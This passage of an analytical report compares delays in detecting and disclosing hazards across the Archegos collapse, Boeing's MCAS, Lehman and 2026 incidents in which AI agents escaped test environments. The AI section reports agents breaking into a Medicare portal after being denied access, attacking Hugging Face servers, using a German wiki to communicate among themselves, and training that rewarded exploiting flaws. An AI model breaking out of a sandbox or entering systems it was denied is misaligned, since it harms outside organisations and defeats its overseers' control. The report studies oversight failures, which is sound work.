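Meanwhile, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March, with the approval of both Prime Services Risk and the credit department. The money came from swap gains that Archegos had left with the bank and could withdraw at any time, so the bank could not simply have refused to pay. But it could have raised the initial margin at three days' notice and applied the money to the increase. If it had kept all $2.4 billion, and nothing else had changed, it would have lost about $3.1 billion instead of $5.5 billion.

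The investigators concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". That verdict rests on limits the bank had set itself and breaches it recorded at the time, so it is not just hindsight. Staff had some excuse for discounting the warnings. The bank had changed its method for calculating potential exposure in January 2020, and many of them distrusted the new figures for every client. Archegos had also met every demand for cash during the market turmoil of that spring. This helps explain their reaction in April 2020, but it is a much weaker excuse for March 2021, when Archegos was far larger than any similar client.

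### What the bank's supervisors received

Three supervisors shared oversight of this business. Credit Suisse's staff in New York dealt with Archegos, and the Federal Reserve oversaw the bank's American operations. The bank recorded the swaps at subsidiaries in London, which the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervised. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, was responsible for the whole group. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any of them knew about Archegos before the default, because supervisors keep most of what banks send them confidential.

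A fourth agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), received a regular report on risk. The CFTC regulates most American swaps, but not those on single shares, which the SEC regulates. Dealers registered with the CFTC, including Credit Suisse's London subsidiary, must report every quarter to their senior managers and directors on their market, credit, liquidity and other risks, and send the CFTC a copy.

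The rule does not require dealers to name their clients, so an accurate report could have described the subsidiary's credit risk without mentioning Archegos. Any quarterly report made before the default would also have missed the growth in the first quarter of 2021, because the last full quarter ended on 31 December 2020 and the next ended on 31 March, five days after the default. A report on the position at the end of December could still have mentioned months of broken limits. Credit Suisse's own risk committees were working with data four to six weeks old.

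An internal audit report that the bank received on 29 October 2020 may have been more useful to a supervisor. The auditors gave the bank's control of clients' credit risk a C-minus. They counted 180 open limit breaches caused by new trading or changes in collateral, on average 47 days old, and 824 caused by market movements, on average 100 days old. Supervisors can normally ask for audit reports. From this one, they would have learned that the bank tolerated broken limits, even if they had never heard of Archegos. They would still have had to work out which of the more than 1,000 open breaches mattered.

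A supervisor could not have learned from any of this how large Archegos's positions were at other banks. To find out, someone would have had to ask every bank about Archegos and add up the answers.

### What Archegos lied about and what nobody asked

The jury that convicted Hwang and his finance chief, Patrick Halligan, found that Archegos had lied. In the *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Damian Williams On The Convictions Of Bill Hwang*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Williams said the two had lied to banks about Archegos's positions to get money, which they used to inflate share prices. The SEC alleged in an April 2022 lawsuit that Archegos had misled banks about the size and concentration of its portfolio and how quickly it could raise cash.

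In February 2021, Archegos told Credit Suisse that it had $6.6 billion in free cash and spare margin at its banks. This somewhat reassured the bank's credit department, which was trying to get more margin from Archegos. About a month later, Archegos had run out. The figure may still have been accurate when given, since falling prices can wipe out spare margin in days.

Archegos's lies only partly explain why the banks failed to protect themselves. In December 2020 Archegos told Credit Suisse that its five largest positions added up to 175% of its capital, which was alarming in itself, even if the true figure was worse. By February the analyst responsible for Archegos worried that it held the same shares through other banks, and that a demand from any of them could force it to sell. He told his superiors, but the bank did not insist that Archegos reveal its full positions.

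The lies explain even less about why regulators did not know Archegos's total. Archegos had no duty to tell them, so it could withhold the total without lying. Even if it had answered every question from its banks truthfully, its swaps would still have been missing from all four reports. The banks might have reduced the danger by demanding more margin or refusing to trade, and some might have warned their supervisors, but the rules did not require them to give a warning.

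Investors who lost money sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, accusing them of selling shares on inside information about Archegos. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025) reports that judges at a hearing noted that ordinary investors might be troubled by how quietly Archegos had built its positions, but also that the SEC allowed the swaps it used. The court ruled for the banks in September 2025, finding that Archegos was not an insider of the companies it had bet on.

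### Penalties and the criminal case

The supervisors announced their penalties on 24 July 2023, more than two years after the default. UBS had to pay the fines because it had bought Credit Suisse the month before. The Federal Reserve imposed a fine of $268.5 million and the PRA one of £87 million. FINMA, which has no power to impose fines, ordered changes to how the bank managed risk. The two fines came to about 7% of the $5.5 billion Credit Suisse had lost on Archegos. The risk of losing that much had not made the bank careful, so the prospect of such a fine probably would not have either.

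Hwang's trial was about whether he had deceived banks and manipulated prices. In closing arguments on 8 July 2024, his lawyer said the trading had been disastrous but legal. Under defence questioning, a former Archegos trader had agreed that one rise in ViacomCBS's share price followed Oprah Winfrey's television interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. On 10 July a Manhattan jury convicted Hwang of ten counts and acquitted him of one charge of market manipulation.

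Judge Alvin Hellerstein sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison on 20 November 2024. Prosecutors had asked for 21 years, and his lawyers had at first asked for no prison at all, which the judge called "utterly ridiculous", according to Bloomberg Law's *Key Takeaways From Hwang Sentencing Over Archegos Collapse* (2024). Halligan received eight years in January 2025. Archegos's former director of risk, who had testified against Hwang, avoided prison.

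The case was still open at the start of 2026. In December 2025 Hwang asked the court to cancel its order that he compensate the banks, because the judge's clerk had accepted a job at a law firm that represented Morgan Stanley. He had also applied for a presidential pardon. Law360's case timeline, *USA v. HWANG*, describes him in December as serving his sentence. But Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction* reported, after the pardon application became public in January, that he was free on bail while he appealed. The second account seems more likely, since it explains why he was not in prison.

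### Swap reporting since November 2021

Since 8 November 2021, dealers have had to report swaps on single shares to data repositories that the SEC can search. The reports identify both sides of each trade, so in principle the SEC can now add up one client's swaps across many banks. The rule would have covered Archegos's swaps even though Credit Suisse recorded them in London, because Archegos was an American firm.

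The SEC had set this date before Archegos collapsed, so the rule was not a response to the collapse. If Archegos had collapsed a year later, the SEC would have had the data. But someone there would still have had to look for a client with large positions at many banks, and Credit Suisse's experience suggests that having the figures is not always enough. The banks still would not have known about Archegos's positions at other banks, because the repositories publish trades without naming the clients.

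On 15 December 2021 the SEC proposed a rule that would have given the banks this information as well. Anyone with a large enough position in swaps on a company's shares would have had to disclose it publicly by the next business day. One of the thresholds was $300 million. In the example with nine banks, each with a $200 million swap, the client would have had to report the full $1.8 billion.

Investment firms objected to public reporting because rivals could copy their strategies or trade against them, and building a position would become more expensive. These are real drawbacks, and they would have affected many investors who posed no danger to anyone. Confidential reporting avoids them but relies on the SEC's staff to notice a problem. With public reporting, each of Archegos's banks, which had the most to lose, could have checked the firm's answers for itself. The SEC asked for more comments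 in 2023 and withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025.

### The four delays

Credit Suisse knew its own exposure to Archegos, but only Archegos knew its total positions, so the two hazards need separate dates. For the bank, the hazard began around the end of February 2020, when Archegos's swaps stopped offsetting its shares but kept their low margins.

| Delay | Credit Suisse's exposure | Archegos's total positions |
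|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 187 days, from 29 February 2020 to the analyst's email of 3 September | None for the figures, which Archegos had all along |
| Disclosure | 204 days, if supervisors first heard at the default on 26 March 2021 | About a year, from the start of its rapid growth in spring 2020 to the week of the collapse |
| Uptake | Not publicly known | A few days at most |
| Action | At most 125 days from the default, by which time the bank had capped clients' positions and set minimum margins | 227 days from the default to the start of swap reporting on 8 November 2021 |

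It is reasonable to date the bank's discovery to the email, even though the analyst who wrote it could not close the account. The bank's head of equities was on the committee that discussed Archegos later that month, so people with authority had the information within weeks. The disclosure figure is less certain because one of the supervisors may have heard something earlier.

The regulators deserve no credit for the short uptake delay in the right-hand column. An SEC spokesperson said on 29 March that the agency had been in touch with firms in the market since the previous week. By then Archegos had told its banks that it could not pay.

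## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026, and when governments were told

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps, with little human direction. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using an agent to research public spending on medicine. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, denied the agent access to some information, so the agent broke in and read files that were not public. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

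OpenAI's computers recorded what its agent did to the Medicare portal, much as Boeing's engineers had written down the main problems with MCAS years before the first crash. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have recognised the breach until August. Agents built by Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other organisations' systems during tests.

The table lists the main incidents, with a dash where press accounts leave a date open.

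| Incident | Event | Company recognised it | Affected party heard | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, from the Prime Minister |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Detected it itself | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Over several weeks | Reportedly by June | – | – | 4 September, from outside researchers |
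| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | – | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | – | September, after a press report |
| One organisation (Meta) | – | – | – | – | August |

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach is the best documented of these incidents, because on 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them in a timeline. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers use to get aggregated figures. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare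 web portal*.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of earlier test and training runs. The company began this search because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Without that incident, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the Medicare breach.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, which is responsible for Medicare, didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The responsible minister's advisers were briefed on 17 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. That day one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety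 Institute, a government body launched earlier in the year, and suggested telling it "as we will get asked when they were advised".

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 18 June | 12 August at the latest | At most 55 days |
| Disclosure | 12 August at the latest | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Uptake | 10 September | 15 September, when the agency confirmed the weakness | 5 days |
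| Action | 15 September | 15 September, when the portal went offline | Same day |

(The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, so the first two delays add up to 83 days if every date is Australian.)

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and explained why the company had been slow to disclose the breach. He said it had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical staff rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

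Wanting more facts would better explain a delay of a few days than one of 29 days. Services Australia could not fix the weakness until it knew about it, and anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people even when the information is partial.

The other reason is probably true, and it means that OpenAI was writing to the owner of a faulty website, which happened to be a government agency, rather than reporting to a regulator. If the agent had broken into a private company's portal instead, a similar email might never have reached the government.

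Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. He also said that OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during tests, and that the week before, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

The government caused part of the delay in telling the public. On 18 September ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would publish first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email. His government was still checking what the agent had done, which is a reason for caution, but the portal had already been offline for nine days.

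The first official account was also incomplete. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contacts with three other government sites as "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the institute from which the agent had tried to get non-public data, according to the later timeline. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

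### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform on which developers share AI models and data. It found and stopped a break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew that they were responsible. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from a letter to the company by Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman:

- 26 May: Agents in an OpenAI test environment first get past the barrier between it and the internet. An internal team notices at around this time.
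- 27 June: A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. On-call staff decide that the test can continue.
- 5 July: OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity again, and testing continues.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in, which it has reported to law enforcement. It does not know who is responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's own data.
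- 19 July: An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have gained access to its internal systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacts Hugging Face and establishes the link.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

During a test of hacking ability, about 700 agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

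OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which gives the company a little too much credit. According to its own later report, the alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's systems and was not part of the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection because Hugging Face had already investigated the attack, published an account and could recognise the stolen credentials. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack until after someone had notified the FBI, which fits these dates.

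How long OpenAI stayed silent depends on the hazard. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it recognised that its agents had attacked the company. But in late May, staff had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI told the public about eight weeks later. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Although it took hindsight to see that the agents would attack another company, it hardly took hindsight to see that agents leaving a closed test environment were a problem, since the environment existed to keep them in.

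Most of the evidence for the early dates also comes from OpenAI itself. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident independently, but Casar complained that OpenAI had let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They therefore could not check what staff saw in May or what happened inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

It is not publicly known when OpenAI itself first told a government. Casar had asked the company whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any agency, and he wrote on 2 September that its reply named none. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack. Mission Local quoted a Californian official as saying that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that European reporting duties might not cover a model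 that was never released.

### What OpenAI knew and did not publish

Some delays had causes other than slow discovery. On 4 September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used the site to communicate with each other. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

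OpenAI had apparently known about the wiki for some time. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited the researchers' view that the company knew of it by June and had taken steps to cut off its agents' access. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that, according to Reuters, the company's leaders had known for weeks. If OpenAI did know by June, it kept quiet for at least 66 days and spoke only after others had published. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

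OpenAI also revealed in July that it had restricted internal use of a model and later lifted the restriction. Both decisions may have been sound, but outsiders learned of them only afterwards and could not question either in time. Casar had asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. In his September letter, he listed this among the questions the company had not answered.

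On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing when a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend, along with six reports of such behaviour, none of them about the Medicare breach. According to news coverage quoted in an Australian ministerial employee's email, OpenAI promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve.

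If the clock had started on 12 August, the slower deadline would have required OpenAI to publicly disclose the Medicare breach by 28 August, 13 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the clock starts only when OpenAI decides an incident is ready, and Kwon said the company had delayed in the Medicare case because it wanted more facts. The deadline might therefore not have changed much.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a government laboratory

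Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, the news agency Anadolu reported. At least three months passed between the first breach and the announcement. Press accounts do not make clear when Anthropic discovered the breaches, so the delay may have been in finding them, in disclosing them, or both.

Anthropic may have found these incidents late. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. It seems likely that the company checked its other records at about the same time. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into sites at several levels of government, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's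 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, describes this as the first known case of a model leaving a test and entering real systems, though Anthropic's breaches began in April. The public first learned of the incident from a press report at least three months later, and Google then confirmed it in September.

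Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security evaluation. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access. Anthropic's tests had been misconfigured too. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the field needed "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments.

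A misconfiguration explains how a model got online, but not why it then broke into somebody's systems. OpenAI's investigation traced this behavior partly to how it trained its models. When the tools that agents were supposed to use did not work, some agents exploited flaws in their surroundings instead, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Better-configured tests would contain such agents but would not remove their tendency to exploit flaws. In the Hugging Face incident, the test had also given the agents no direct internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in other software.

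In August, OpenAI described incidents that occurred while outside organizations were testing its models. One tester, the British government's AI Security Institute, had allowed internet access to make its test realistic. A government can therefore also cause an incident when it tests agents itself.

### The inquiries that followed

Members of Congress started with letters, though a letter from a single member does not compel an answer. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July, ten days after the company's announcement, and Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 August. Casar sent his first questions on 10 August, received an answer on 31 August and called it insufficient.

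Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, announced a Senate investigation on 9 September, which carries more weight because he chairs the subcommittee conducting it. He accused OpenAI of being "reckless" in continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions, Deccan Chronicle reported.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has the power to demand documents. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It asked about the incidents and the companies' safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy policies. The FTC is reportedly investigating whether the companies broke consumer protection law, a narrower question than whether their agents are safe.

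Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and California followed on 16 November. California claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then obstructed the inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI had made 27 incidents public by the time California sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

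No court has tested these allegations, and a loss of control does not necessarily involve breaking into someone else's systems. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the state. The part of its statement that CBS published does not dispute the figure of 80 incidents. If that figure is right, California's officials knew about roughly three times as many incidents as the public did because they had made a legally binding request for the information.

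OpenAI itself may still not know how many organisations were affected. By 1 October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but it had not finished reviewing some 50 petabytes of data. The review reaches back to tests in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models read the records.

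Finding new incidents seems to have become faster. California's complaint describes an agent that escaped from a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI noticed within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

None of the American inquiries appears to have published findings by the end of November. The Australian hearings had led to an apology, and the released documents had provided a timeline of the breach. In October the Australian government was still reviewing the breach and considering whether it was illegal. The government was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. Dedicated AI safety legislation could follow in 2027.

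## The causes of delay compared across the cases

The table gives the length of each delay as far as public evidence allows. "None" means the firm knowingly created the hazard or had the figures all along.

| Hazard | Discovery | Disclosure | Uptake | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS: slow pilot response | At least 124 days | 2,188 days by the first crash, and apparently still running | Not known | Not known |
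| MCAS: added power | None | A few months, to flight-test staff | Over two years | At most 126 days |
| MCAS: repeated activation | 77 days | About 870 days, ended by the first crash | At most 9 days | 126 days |
| AOA Disagree alert | 743 days | At least 445 days | Not known | At most 135 days |
| Lehman's liquidity pool | None | Up to 62 days (New York Fed) or 85 days (SEC) | Up to 23 days for the New York Fed's president | No correction before the bankruptcy |
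| Credit Suisse's exposure to Archegos | 187 days | 204 days, if supervisors first heard at the default | Not known | At most 125 days |
| Archegos's total positions | None | About a year | A few days at most | 227 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | 5 days | Same day |
| Hugging Face attack | 9 days | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| German wiki | Not known | At least 66 days, to the public, if OpenAI knew by June | Not known | Not known |
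| Anthropic, Google and Meta breaches | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The slowest stage differed from case to case. Disclosure was the slowest stage at Boeing, except with the AOA Disagree alert, which the company took even longer to discover than to disclose. Officials understood the problem with Lehman's liquidity pool, but nobody corrected it. Many dates for uptake are missing, probably because firms and agencies date their letters but hardly anyone records when an official understands one.

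The MCAS rows also show that whether a firm disclosed a hazard can depend on how the hazard is defined. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the added power within months, so it can truthfully say that it disclosed the redesign, but it did not pass on its engineers' worries about repeated activation.

### Eight causes

Some of the delay came from letting a firm's own staff do the checking. At Credit Suisse, the team that controlled the risk from Archegos belonged to the business that earned money from Archegos. With MCAS, Boeing employees did the final checks for the FAA. According to the House Transportation Committee, the FAA at first kept the authority to approve both safety analyses that dealt with MCAS. It handed the first approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the second in January 2017, in the same step in which it rejected a draft that needed corrections. At Lehman, by contrast,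 the New York Fed ran its own stress tests, which revealed a problem but did not lead anyone to act.

An assessment also goes out of date when the thing it covers changes. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the March 2016 redesign, and the international panel that reviewed the certification found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans either. Credit Suisse set a low margin for Archegos when Archegos's bets offset each other, and kept it when they no longer did. But reviewing a change does not always help. Boeing retested the AOA Disagree software after its supplier changed it in 2015 and still missed the new fault.

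A reassuring label can keep a hazard out of a thorough review. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, although it differed even from the MCAS that Boeing had put on the KC-46, an Air Force tanker, which read at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. The certification of the MAX produced 88 issue papers on particular features of the aircraft, but none specifically about MCAS. The international panel thought the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the system. The label "family office" similarly exempted Archegos from the reports that hedge funds file. Hugging Face, by contrast, treated its incident as a break-in and told law enforcement within days.

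Known measurement dates explain only some of the delays. Lehman used Repo 105 to shrink its reported debts at the end of each quarter, which worked because it knew when outsiders would look. Archegos benefited from reporting dates without planning to, since quarterly risk reports would have missed its growth in early 2021. Dates made no difference at Boeing, where a test result showing a pilot's slow reaction stayed in internal documents for years. An inspector who asked for those documents could have found it at any time during those years.

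Information can also reach several bodies without anyone combining it. The FAA's own test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS by the summer of 2016, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, but the staff who most needed to know did not. The FAA has not fully fixed this problem, as the Department of Transportation OIG still lists as open a recommendation that the group that sets pilot training formally document its approvals. With Archegos, different banks each held part of the information. Services Australia ran the Medicare portal itself and closed it on the day it confirmed the weakness, which suggests that having one responsible body helps.

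No rule required Boeing to report the ten-second test, or Archegos to report its total positions, and neither did so. The case of the AOA Disagree alert suggests that regulators should not rely on a duty to report to fix this. Boeing did not disclose a fault in the alert for more than a year, even though the fault meant that most aircraft did not match their approved design. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House inquiry, later asked the inspector general to review the FAA's refusal to act over the alert. A firm has less reason to obey a disclosure rule if it expects no penalty for breaking it.

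Only the Boeing case offers direct evidence that staff were afraid to speak up, and it comes from both the company and its regulator. Boeing's 2016 survey found this fear among the ARs. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, dated February 2020, 34% of respondents named fear of retribution as a reason employees do not report safety issues, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

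That second belief may be harder to change, because people who did speak up often got nowhere. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to the 737's general manager that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. His complaint was about work in the factory, not MCAS. He got a meeting five weeks later, but Boeing continued to increase production. A Credit Suisse analyst criticized Archegos's risk team just as bluntly in September 2020, and the bank did little for six months.

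Finally, some regulators knew about a hazard but delayed acting on it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying despite its own forecast of more crashes, and the New York Fed did not ask Lehman to correct a reserve that the Fed knew was overstated. Services Australia acted at once, but closing a statistics website is far less disruptive than grounding a fleet or risking a run on a bank. This probably explains the difference in speed more than the officials' character does. Early delays can therefore lead to later ones, because removing a hazard usually becomes more disruptive once many people depend on the product.

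### If the regulator had known when the firm did

Earlier knowledge would have helped only if someone had both the power and the will to act on it. The next table covers whether anyone had both. The last column is necessarily a judgement, based mostly on how the same people behaved when they did know something.

| Case | Decisive fact | Who had the power to act? | Would they have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
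| MCAS before certification | The slow test pilot and repeated activation | FAA | Probably on the design, less certainly on training |
| MCAS between the crashes | The FAA's own estimate of 15 crashes | FAA | No, it had the estimate and waited |
| AOA Disagree alert | Most aircraft lacked a working alert | FAA | It might have demanded an earlier repair |
| Lehman's liquidity pool | Lehman had pledged billions of it to other banks | SEC, at least through influence | Doubtful |
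| Credit Suisse's exposure | Archegos was far over its limits | Three supervisors | Not known |
| Archegos's total positions | The same shares backed swaps at many banks | The banks and their supervisors | Some banks probably would have |
| Medicare portal | An agent had read files that were not public | Services Australia | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | Agents were reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI, but not clearly any agency | OpenAI let testing continue |

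The case for early disclosure is strongest for MCAS before certification. In June 2016 no airline was flying the MAX, and every aircraft already had a second sensor that the software could have used. The FAA would only have had to withhold approval until Boeing changed the design. Making MCAS compare the two sensors might well have prevented both crashes, because each began with a false reading from one sensor.

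There are reasons to doubt that the FAA would have insisted on everything it should have. Its managers had overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Boeing would also have fought any demand for simulator training. In March 2017 its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it. A software change before certification would have cost Boeing much less than simulator training, so the FAA could probably have secured one more easily.

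By December 2018 the FAA had most of the facts but did not know about the ten-second test. If it had, it might have raised its estimate of 15 crashes, but it had not grounded the aircraft on the basis of that estimate, and it isn't clear that it would have done so with a higher one. Ali Bahrami, its top safety official, told the committee in December 2019 that he was unaware of the test, although a widely reported hearing had made it public five weeks earlier. He might still not have known about the test even if the FAA had been told sooner.

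Lehman's pool is a similar case, because both agencies did not correct the public figure after learning that it was too high. Telling them both everything in June would have given them more time to prepare for a failure, but there is little sign that they would have corrected the figure.

Archegos differs from the other cases because the banks that needed the information stood to lose their own money. A bank that learned eight others held the same position would have had a strong reason to ask for more margin. But a financial motive does not guarantee that a bank will act, since Credit Suisse ignored its own limits for months with billions at stake.

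### Concealment and lawful silence

Deliberate deception is most clearly proven in the Archegos case, where a jury found that the firm had lied to its banks, though Hwang has appealed. But the firm's silence towards regulators was lawful. Boeing's silence about the ten-second test was apparently lawful too, and OpenAI's silence about the Hugging Face attack may have been.

Whether Boeing concealed MCAS remains in dispute. A May 2013 entry in its compliance database contained the problem statement "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" and a recommendation to look into dropping the name MCAS. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee in a letter of 3 September 2020 that it had not hidden the system. It said that its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new, and that the team that discussed the name in 2013 had decided to keep it. The committee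 answered that the team had also agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

The two accounts are compatible. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, but some of its employees planned to make it sound familiar so that it would attract less work. That is worse than staying silent, though the committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators. The committee also says it is "difficult to know" whether Boeing meant to deceive when it left MCAS out of manuals and did not share the test result. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called its findings "partisan". That is a reason to be cautious about the committee's wording, but less so about the dated emails it quotes.

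DeFazio and Larsen say Boeing concealed the fault in the AOA Disagree alert, while Boeing had decided internally that the fault did not affect safety. The supplier that wrote the software wrongly believed Boeing had told airlines. The supplier therefore seems to have regarded telling them as normal practice, which weakens Boeing's case for waiting.

The argument over Lehman's pool is partly about definitions, since no regulation specified what the pool could contain. The latest dispute, over California's claim that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry, has no verdict yet.

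Regulators may also withhold information. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the 737 MAX crashes. The committee's staff began hearing from whistleblowers in April 2019, weeks after the second crash.

### The problem with studying failures

Something went wrong in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often each cause leads to delay. Delegation illustrates the problem because it is so common. Suppose that 1,000 new aircraft systems go through certification, with manufacturers' staff checking 940 of them (close to their real share in 2018) and the FAA checking 60. If 5% of each group turn out to be dangerous, manufacturers' staff will have checked 47 of the 50 dangerous systems, even though the systems they checked were no more likely to be dangerous than those the FAA checked.

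| Who checked | Systems | Dangerous | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' staff | 940 | 47 | 5% |
| FAA | 60 | 3 | 5% |

An investigator who studied only the 50 dangerous systems would find that manufacturers' staff had checked 94% of them. Delegation would look like the main cause, even though in this example it made no difference. To measure its effect, the investigator would also have to study the 950 safe systems.

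A case where a cause was absent can show that delay happens without it, as with the alert that Boeing retested. But most of the cases had several causes at once, so this comparison cannot show how much sooner a regulator would have learned of a hazard if one cause alone had been missing. Stein and colleagues selected nine high-risk industries rather than selecting failures, but they caution that their comparison does not establish causes either.

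The evidence is also uneven. Far more is public about Boeing's internal records than about what Credit Suisse's supervisors knew. This is partly why Boeing appears under almost every cause. Emails like Boeing's may exist at other firms that no committee has investigated.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

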